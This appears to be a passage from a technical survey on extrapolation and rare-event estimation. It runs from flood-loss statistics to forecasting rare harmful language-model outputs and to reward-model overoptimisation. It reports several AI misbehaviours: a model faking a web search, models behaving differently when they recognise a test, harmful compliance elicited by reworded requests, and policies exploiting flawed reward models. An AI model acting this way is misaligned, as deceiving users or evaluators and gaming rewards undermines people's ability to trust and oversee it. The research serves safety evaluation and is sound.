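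A method that Pfister and Bühlmann published in 2024 assumes less about the noise and more about the curve. As Engelke and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that a chosen derivative of the average outcome is no more extreme outside the data than inside, and it returns an upper and a lower bound instead of a single prediction. For x² learned between −3 and 3, the slope runs from −6 to 6. If the slope stays within those limits, the value at x = 6 must lie between 9 − 18 = −9 and 9 + 18 = 27. The true value, 36, falls outside these bounds because the slope of x² keeps growing. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the upper and lower bounds based on it both equal 36.

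The user therefore has to choose the right derivative, and the training data cannot confirm the choice. For an exponential curve every choice is wrong, since all its derivatives keep growing. If a dam fails at 300 millimetres of rain, the loss jumps, and no bound learned from smaller storms allows for that. Higher derivatives are also much harder to estimate from noisy data.

### Ranks and directions

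*Progression*, from a 2024 paper by Buriticá and Engelke, first converts both the input and the outcome to a common scale based on how rare each value is. On this scale (the Laplace distribution), a value exceeded with a small probability p becomes ln(1/(2p)). Engelke and colleagues explain that in many cases the median outcome then depends almost linearly on a large input:

median of Y* ≈ a·X* + b·(X*)^β, with a between −1 and 1 and β at least 0 and below 1

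Suppose the insurer estimates a = 0.8 and b = 0 from its data, and a storm then brings rainfall that only one storm in 10,000 exceeds. The rainfall becomes 8.52 on the new scale, so the median loss is 6.81 on that scale, a level exceeded in about one flood in 1,800. The insurer's earlier tail fit converts this to about 97 million. The prediction also needs a tail fit for the rainfall, to establish that the storm was a 1-in-10,000 event.

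Because the method works with how rare values are, it handles a curve that steepens or levels off fairly well, as long as the curve keeps rising. The line is misleading when the relationship changes among the largest inputs. For example, losses might start to fall above a certain rainfall because the authorities evacuate people and close the floodgates, but data from smaller storms would still show losses rising with rainfall. With several inputs, the method also assumes that their effects add up, which is false if heavy rain is dangerous only when the river is already high. Even when the assumptions hold, Buriticá and Engelke can control the relative error only up to a distance that depends on the sample size.

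Another approach ignores the size of very large inputs and uses only their direction. Suppose the insurer wants to use rainfall at two stations to predict whether an embankment will fail. It converts each reading to one divided by the probability of exceeding it, so a storm with 1-in-100 rain at one station and 1-in-50 rain at the other becomes (100, 50). A much rarer storm at (1,000, 500) lies in the same direction from the origin and gets the same prediction. The insurer trains this *angular predictor* only on the largest storms in its data.

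Engelke and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, the best angular classifier makes almost as few errors on very large inputs as the best classifier of any kind. One condition is that both classes remain common among the largest inputs. This condition fails if every storm above a certain size destroys the embankment. An angular classifier trained on storms that the embankment sometimes survived would still predict safety for some directions, however large the storm. The version for numerical outcomes also requires a bounded outcome, so it could predict the share of a property's value that a flood destroys, but not a total loss with no upper limit.

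### Intervals at very low error rates

*Conformal prediction* turns almost any predictor into one that gives intervals with a guaranteed error rate. The insurer fits a model to 800 losses and keeps the other 200 for calibration. For each of these, it computes a score, the actual loss minus the model's predicted upper limit. To be wrong at most a fraction α of the time, it takes the score ranked

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

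from the smallest, where n is the number of calibration losses, and adds that score to the upper limit for each new flood. For n = 200 and α = 5%, this is the 191st score. If that score is 4 million and the model's limit for a new flood is 60 million, the interval extends to 64 million.

The guarantee needs only exchangeability, which makes the new score equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks, however bad the model is. But ranks give no information about how far a new score could exceed the other 200. If the insurer wants an error rate of 0.1%, the formula's cutoff is the 201st of 200 scores, which the method sets to infinity by convention, so the interval contains every possible loss. A finite interval at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration losses.

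The guarantee is also an average over all floods. Intervals that cover every ordinary flood but only half of the worst 2% still have 99% coverage.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) replaces the missing score with one from a generalized Pareto tail fitted to the calibration scores. The point estimate was too low in many of its simulations, so the paper uses the upper end of a confidence interval. For an error rate of 0.1%, it takes a 99.95% confidence interval for the level that a new score exceeds with probability 0.05%. The prediction can then fail only if the interval misses the true level or the new score exceeds that level, and the probability that either happens is at most 0.1%.

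In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and error rates down to 1 in 100,000, the version with profile likelihood intervals met its target in nearly every setting, but it was often wider than necessary, especially when the tail was light. With 1,000 cases and the lowest error rate, the calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of runs. The researchers recommend using a resampling method instead in those cases.

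They also used data from the Aare again, with ten years for calibration and 38 for testing. Ordinary conformal intervals were infinite at the two lowest error rates. The new intervals were finite, and the river exceeded them no more often than intended. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, however, only 1.4 exceedances were expected in the whole test, and a method with twice the intended error rate would produce one or none roughly a quarter of the time. The researchers left out the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed, so the test does not include the 2005 flood.

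Pasche and colleagues give up the original guarantee to get a finite interval. They must instead assume that the tail has reached its limiting shape at the chosen threshold and that the confidence interval is accurate.

### Checking the forecast tail

A forecast is *calibrated* if outcomes fall below its 90th percentile 90% of the time, below its 50th percentile half the time, and so on. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives an example of a forecaster who passes this test and still gets the extremes wrong. The forecaster knows the true distribution, but each forecast is an equal mix of that distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down, depending on a coin flip. The errors from the two shifts cancel exactly in the calibration test. If the true tail is exponential and falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit, mixing in the upward shift multiplies the forecast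 probability of an extreme by 1.86 and mixing in the downward shift multiplies it by 0.68, so on average the forecasts overstate that probability by 27%.

*Tail calibration* tests forecasts only for outcomes above a high threshold, using two checks. First, the insurer adds up the forecast probabilities of a loss above 20 million and compares the total with the number of losses that exceeded it. Then, for each loss above 20 million, it computes the forecast probability of a smaller loss, given that the loss exceeds 20 million. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the forecast tail is too thin.

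A perfect forecaster passes the test because the test compares each large loss with the forecast for large losses rather than the average forecast. The test also avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because someone who always predicts disaster fails the part that counts large losses.

Neither tail calibration nor ordinary calibration implies the other, so an insurer has to check both. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss, so that the model learns to be calibrated in the tail.

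The check still depends on the number of large losses. If the insurer's forecasts overstated the chance of a loss above 20 million by 27%, they would predict about 64 such losses where 50 occurred. A count of 50 varies by about 7 either way by chance alone, so even an error this large would be hard to establish. The records contain no losses above 80 million, so the insurer can only assume that a tail that fits at 20 million still fits at 80 million.

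## Forecasting rare harmful outputs of language models from small tests

Suppose one query in a million leads a language model to give dangerous instructions. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing this failure, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 such responses daily. If a test of 1,000 queries finds no failures, that is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. Measuring rarer failures directly requires much larger tests. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), it takes 10 million responses to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate.

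The flood insurer can extrapolate from losses below 80 million because each loss has a size. A developer who records only whether each query failed has no similar values to extrapolate from if none did.

### A probability for every query

A model's responses to the same query vary randomly, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a response to it shows a particular behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 responses and refuses the rest of the time, the elicitation probability is about 0.001, although a test with one response would almost certainly record a refusal.

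Language models often have a small probability of responding harmfully to a harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

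The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment. It can be tiny even when a harmful response is likely. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is also 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance, which they call the *aggregate risk*.

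### A line through the ten highest scores

The forecast of worst-query risk has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, of which there might be 1,000.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 0.0001 becomes −2.22, and 0.5 becomes 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can continue forever without predicting a probability above 1.
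3. Rank the scores. The i-th highest of 1,000 is roughly the level that a fraction i/1,001 of all queries exceed.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(fraction above ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set the fraction to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose the line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the level that one query in 100 exceeds and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it keeps shrinking by a third:

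| Queries in deployment | Forecast worst-query risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail, which is the case γ = 0 in the limit theorems. Jones and colleagues support this choice by noting that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law with more training, and that drawing more queries is a little like more training, since both search for a better result. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but only a weak reason to trust it far beyond the data. Ten scores also determine the slope only to within about a third. In the example, an error of that size changes the forecast for 100,000 queries to 1 in 200 or 1 in 24.

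### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. They tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. They compared fitting a line to the top ten scores with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

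| | Line | Log-normal fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts below the actual risk | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecast was within one order of magnitude of the actual risk 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

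The line estimates the level that one query in n exceeds, so even an accurate line would underestimate the highest of n queries 63% of the time, not half the time as Jones and colleagues write of an unbiased method. The underestimation rate of 34% therefore shows that the forecasts were usually too high, which is the safer direction. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a line through ten scores gives forecasts that are too high on average even if the tail is perfectly straight.

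Most of these tests measured the probability of one prewritten sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a key term. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the test.

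The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no test prompt had made the worrying answer more likely than not, the method's forecasts were off by an average of 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

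### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Sampling whole responses is expensive when only one in 10,000 is harmful. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with reweighted sampling. They draw responses from a distribution in which harmful ones are more common, then weight each harmful response by

probability under the tested model / probability under the sampling distribution

A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely under the sampling distribution than under the model being tested counts as 1/1,000. Harmless responses count as zero, and the average over all responses is an unbiased estimate of the elicitation probability. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10–20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful response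 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the automated judge that labels responses as harmful carry over into the estimates.

These estimates could replace the prewritten sentences in the line forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same use for its own sampling method.

Angell and colleagues also made a forecast for unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

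1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9% of test queries each have at most a 10% chance of producing a harmful output, then 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including one above 10%. Such forecasts were accurate when a random 30% of 7,725 queries served as the test and the rest as the deployment.

This is an easier problem than the one Jones and colleagues studied. The formula takes F directly from the test queries, without fitting a tail, so it assigns zero probability to any risk above the highest one in the test. The 7,725 queries also consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. A random split almost certainly puts some rewordings of every request in the test set, so the deployment queries were just new wordings of requests already in the test.

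### When deployment queries differ from test queries

Both forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, but note that attackers may adapt and people may find new uses for a model.

Even a random sample can miss a rare type of query, just as the insurer's 1,000 losses may not include a dam failure. If one query in 10,000 is of a type that produces the harmful behaviour half the time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of that type, but a deployment of a million queries would include about 100 such queries.

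Kim and colleagues found that failures cluster like this, at least in simple arithmetic. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of several word problems. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b involved a single value, 2/7.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the line forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test and deployment prompts were random parts of the same collection, so a change in users can't explain the error. The likely causes are a tail that isn't straight and types of prompt too rare to appear in the test. This result is the strongest evidence against relying on the 34% figure, because forecasts that were usually too high for one behaviour were too low for another.

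In a separate experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest type of extraction attempt and the deployment contained the other types, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures such as KL divergence and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. A developer therefore can't validate the forecast by checking that test queries resemble real ones overall.

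They propose training the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 and 60. They warn that this training may lower a model's risk scores without making it safer.

The best evidence from a real deployment is more encouraging, but it concerns more common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT users' conversations with earlier models and had a new model write the next response. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the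 actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Differences between the simulation and the real product caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in users' queries between releases mattered less. But the releases were only months apart, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that this would still be true after a major change in what a model can do.

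A model may also respond differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the elicitation probabilities measured in that test are too low, however well the queries match real ones.

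People who deliberately search for harmful responses break the assumption most directly. They can keep rewording a request until it works, so a forecast based on random queries can be far too low. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewordings, not designed as attacks, could change the probability that a request elicits a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

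### How often and how bad

Worst-query risk measures the probability of a behaviour, not the damage it does. A 90% chance of a mild insult is therefore a higher worst-query risk than a 1% chance of instructions that could kill thousands of people. If the flood insurer's chatbot wrongly promises cover in one response in 100,000, a million responses will contain about ten such promises. The forecast is the same whether those promises cost 10,000 each or one of them concerns a flood that costs 80 million.

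To forecast severity, a developer needs a number for how bad each response is, which is simple for some harms. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use the length of a response, since extremely long ones waste computing power. They estimate the chance of exceeding each length in stages. If one prompt in ten leads to more than 1,000 tokens, and one in ten of those leads to more than 4,000, the chance of exceeding 4,000 is 1 in 100. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to the worst ones so far, so it needs far fewer responses than random sampling. The estimates depend on the artificial distribution from which the prompts come, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates do not show how often users would see such responses.

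Harm to people is much harder to score. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted generalized Pareto tails to toxicity scores between 0 and 1. On the raw scores, estimates of the shape parameter γ for four models ranged from 0.9 to 1.2. A value above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale and raised the threshold, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. Small samples were also misleading. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise γ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Even a perfect fit would describe only how confident a classifier is that a text is toxic, which may have little to do with the damage the text causes.

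All of these methods also require the developer to name the harm beforehand. Williams and colleagues partly avoid this by using an automated system to search the simulated conversations for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In hindsight, this search would have found the calculator behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. And if the failure depends on an ability that earlier models lacked, old conversations may never trigger it.

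## How reward models score responses unlike their training examples

Suppose the flood insurer trains its chatbot to get high scores from a reward model, which learned to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The chatbot will soon give some answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model will still score them.

### What a score measures

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two responses, then

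P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave that choice.

| Score difference | Implied chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response | Penalty if they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
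| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The formula contains only the score difference, and sometimes the data don't determine even that. If people choose A three times out of four, the average penalty is lowest at a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. But if they choose A every time, the penalty keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes the two scores apart for as long as it runs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this happens with a common kind of data, in which a judge picks the best of N responses and the developer pairs it with a worse one from the same batch. In practice the scores stay finite because training stops or developers limit them, so how high a score is depends partly on those decisions.

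A score difference measures how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much better it is. If everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the difference in their scores can grow as large as the difference between sound and fatal evacuation advice. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out that strength of preference matters when a system must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. They infer strength from other signals, for example by treating a person's faster choices as stronger preferences. In tests with simulated response times, their method matched a standard reward model with 61–83% of the data, but it still learns only from responses that people compared.

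The way developers build the pairs also changes the scale. Pukdee and colleagues derive the ideal score for a simplified case in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. When each individual response is rare, it is approximately

score = ln N + (N − 1) · ln F + constant

where F is the fraction of ordinary responses that this response beats. The best response and the median one differ by 0.69 if N is 2 and by 10.4 if N is 16, although the responses are the same. Only rank enters the formula. A response slightly better than every ordinary one and a response vastly better than all of them both have an F of 1, so they get the same ideal score.

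### Scores with a ceiling

Some reward models learn from ratings, say from 1 to 10, instead of comparisons. A rater who has already given a 10 can't give a better answer a higher rating. If the model outputs a weighted average of the ten possible ratings, its score can't exceed 10 either.

Language models that act as judges can have a similar upper limit on their scores. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that asks a language model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, which can't exceed 1. On the Bradley–Terry curve, moving the input from 5 to 10 raises the probability by less than 0.007, so such a judge barely separates good answers from superb ones.

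A ceiling on scores limits how much one wrong score can distort an average, so developers sometimes pass scores through a sigmoid. This doesn't prevent wrong rankings, since a bad answer mistakenly scored 0.999 still beats a good one scored 0.99. Scales also have a lowest score, so an answer that costs a customer $10,000 and one that costs $80 million may both get a 1 out of 10.

Razin and colleagues also tested how the design of a reward model affects its accuracy on unfamiliar responses. The usual *explicit* reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the whole response. An *implicit* one uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the response before and after training:

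score = β · ln(probability after / probability before)

where β is a fixed constant. The researchers trained both kinds from six language models on the same comparisons. The implicit models were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but similar or better on mathematics and code. The researchers attribute this to the implicit models' dependence on exact wording, because raising the score of one response can leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. These tests measured whether the better response got the higher score, so they don't show whether the sizes of the scores were sensible.

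### From compared responses to optimised ones

A policy under optimisation favours whatever the reward model overrates, which is a harder test than a fixed set of paraphrases. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on the resulting error for rewards between 0 and 1:

average reward error under the new policy ≤ C × typical error on the training responses

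The typical error is the root mean square error. C is the square root of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's responses before taking the root.

If a policy always gives a response that its starting policy gave once in 1,000 tries, C is √1,000, or about 32. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 on that response and correct on all others. Its root-mean-square training error is √(1/1,000), or about 0.032. The limit on its error under the new policy is 32 × 0.032, or about 1, and the actual error is 1 every time. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is only 6.9, so a modest divergence can be enough to turn a small training error into a large one.

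In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model may learn that length is good without limit. That rule ranks the answers in the data correctly, but optimisation then produces very long answers, outside the range of the data, that are no better. The researchers had observed this problem in other experiments.

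### The overoptimisation experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how far optimisation can go before quality falls. Human judgments were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-type language models against the proxies.

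The proxy reward kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the gold score R, measured from the starting policy's average:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, among other things. For best-of-N, the formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, the optimised responses are worse than the policy's original ones. For reinforcement learning, the formula returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

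The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for reward under best-of-N sampling using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where the divergence is 10. The formula also fit the new data, so it correctly predicted results outside the range used to choose it.

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

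Random error of the same size everywhere would not explain the fall. In the earlier search through a million candidates, where errors were as spread out as true values, the winner was half as good as predicted but still much better than average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, although heavy-tailed errors could also make extra optimisation useless. Their results are also limited because the gold model resembled the proxies more than a person would, and the experiments do not measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

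Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models to find how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% when M increases 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, but M and √M clearly did not.

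Aouad and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. They recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The proof treats the rewards of different responses as independent, which means that comparisons reveal nothing about a response that nobody compared. In the experiments, however, the test prompts were all new, so the gains came from generalising to new responses. The formula fits well, but the theory explains only loosely why it should.

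### Updating the reward model as the policy shifts

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each round covers an equal distance and that α and β stay the same. Under these assumptions, k rounds raise the final gold score for reinforcement learning by βd ln k. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

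Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid the cost of new labels by reweighting the old comparisons. Each comparison gets a weight equal to the product, over its two responses, of

probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy

If both responses in a comparison have become three times as likely under the current policy, the comparison counts nine times as much in retraining. The retrained reward model then fits best on the responses the current policy tends to give, and may fit less well on those it no longer gives. This weighting helps when no single setting of the reward model fits both groups of responses well.

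In a summarisation task with Pythia 1B, a small language model, the share of summaries that a gold model rated above a reference summary rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with three rounds of the new method. The method also changes the KL penalty so that it limits the policy's distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement in that run came without any change to the reward model.

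The reweighting was also very slight. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. It is hard to say how much of the remaining improvement came from the weights and how much from retraining itself.

Reweighting also can't help if the training data contains no relevant comparisons. If the starting policy gives a certain type of response once in a million tries, 100,000 comparisons have about an 18% chance of including it. Generating new responses without new human judgments may not help either. Ackermann and colleagues tested an existing method that retrains the reward model on artificially labeled responses from the current policy, and it did worse than standard training in three of four tests.

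Best-of-N pairs include more high-quality responses from the start, but Pukdee and colleagues found that a large N leaves few comparisons between middling responses. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, reward models trained with N = 2 were up to 10% more accurate than those trained with N = 8. On real prompts, models trained with a small N never overtook those trained with a large N, but they caught up when there were enough pairs. Training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16, and required half as many generated responses.

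The most useful responses to train on depend on which mistakes the developer wants to prevent. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. An insurer that trains a reward model only on comparisons between excellent answers may therefore get one that is poor at recognising dangerous answers. These experiments measured the reward models' accuracy but did not optimise a policy against them.

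### When several reward models agree

A developer can train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The models fit the same kind of data but start from different random settings or learn from different subsets, so their scores may diverge on responses unlike the training examples. To be cautious, the developer can then train the policy to maximise the lowest of their scores instead of the average.

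Raw scores from two reward models can't be compared directly, because the models can have different zero points even when every score difference between responses is the same. Comparing preference probabilities avoids this problem, but it can hide large differences in how the models score an extreme response, because score differences of 5 and 50 both become probabilities above 99%.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset, using preferences from an AI judge instead of people. They then sorted comparisons on new prompts by how much the five predicted probabilities varied. The average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the most. Disagreement is informative, but it is only a weak warning of error.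 Overall, 24.3% of predictions were wrong, so the tenth with the most disagreement contained only about one in six of the errors. A randomly chosen error had more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless signal.

The researchers then trained one language model to write a response and another to write an alternative that would make the five models disagree. The share of comparisons with disagreement above a fixed threshold rose from 10.0% to 33.7%. The share that were above the threshold and also judged incorrectly rose from 4.4% to 9.6%, so this method found useful cases for people to label. But about half of the errors in the new comparisons were below the threshold.

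Formenti and colleagues note that all the models in an ensemble may agree on a wrong preference. Comparing their scores won't reveal a shared error, because it only detects differences in how the models extrapolate. If longer answers win throughout the data, all five models can learn to reward length and will then overrate a 10,000-word answer. The 100 networks that Pastore and Carnini trained on x² had the same weakness, since they all extrapolated in straight lines.

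### Better than the best demonstration

Sometimes developers want a reward model to extrapolate. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues trained systems on poor demonstrations of Atari games and simulated robot tasks. The systems often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

Earlier methods fitted a reward that made the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, so they tended to reproduce the demonstrator's faults. Brown and colleagues instead ranked the demonstrations from worst to best. They trained a network to assign a reward to each moment, using the Bradley–Terry loss to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. For the robots, they cut as few as nine demonstrations into overlapping pieces of 50 steps and trained the network on 5,000 random pairs of these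 pieces. They then trained a second program to maximise the reward.

The sum of a policy's per-step rewards can go beyond the range seen in training even when every state is familiar. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, and the best demonstrator falls after 400 steps. A policy that stays upright for 1,000 steps earns a total of 1,000 without entering any unfamiliar state.

Going faster than any demonstration requires extrapolation. The robots' task was to move forward as fast as possible without falling, so if the better demonstrations were faster, a reward that kept rising with speed was also correct beyond the demonstrated speeds. The same approach would fail for an alloy whose strength peaks at 5% of an additive, because in a ranking of alloys with 0 to 4%, those with more additive would always place higher.

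The experiments had other advantages. In the robot tests, the rankings came from the true scores, although Brown and colleagues report that the method also tolerated considerable noise in the rankings. The reward was the average output of five networks, each rescaled to a common spread. The researchers also added a standard penalty for using too much force, which ruled out some extreme movements. That penalty alone did not teach the robots to move forward, so they needed the learned reward.

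In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that rewards learned from preferences fail quite easily. They identified three conditions that make a wrong reward more likely: irrelevant features that happen to accompany success, noise in the preferences, and missing information about the situation. Optimising a wrong reward drove the policy away from the training data, into situations where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

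*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites an example from the game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Agents could confuse running right with getting the coin, and the training levels provided no way to tell the two apart.

Some of the success in games may also arise because many games reward exploration. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that outperforms its demonstrations partly by exploring unfamiliar situations, and acknowledges that the method relies on tasks in which seeking novelty also earns a high true reward. This is often true in games where new areas bring more points, but in flood planning the unfamiliar situations may be the ones to avoid.

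## How large scoring errors determine the result of optimisation

A reward model's score is the true value of the response plus an error:

U = V + X

U is the proxy reward, V is the true value and X is the error. A response with a score of 10 may be excellent, or it may be ordinary and overrated by 9. Optimisation raises the average of U, but how much V rises depends on how rare very large errors are and which responses have them.

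### A large gain for almost no KL divergence

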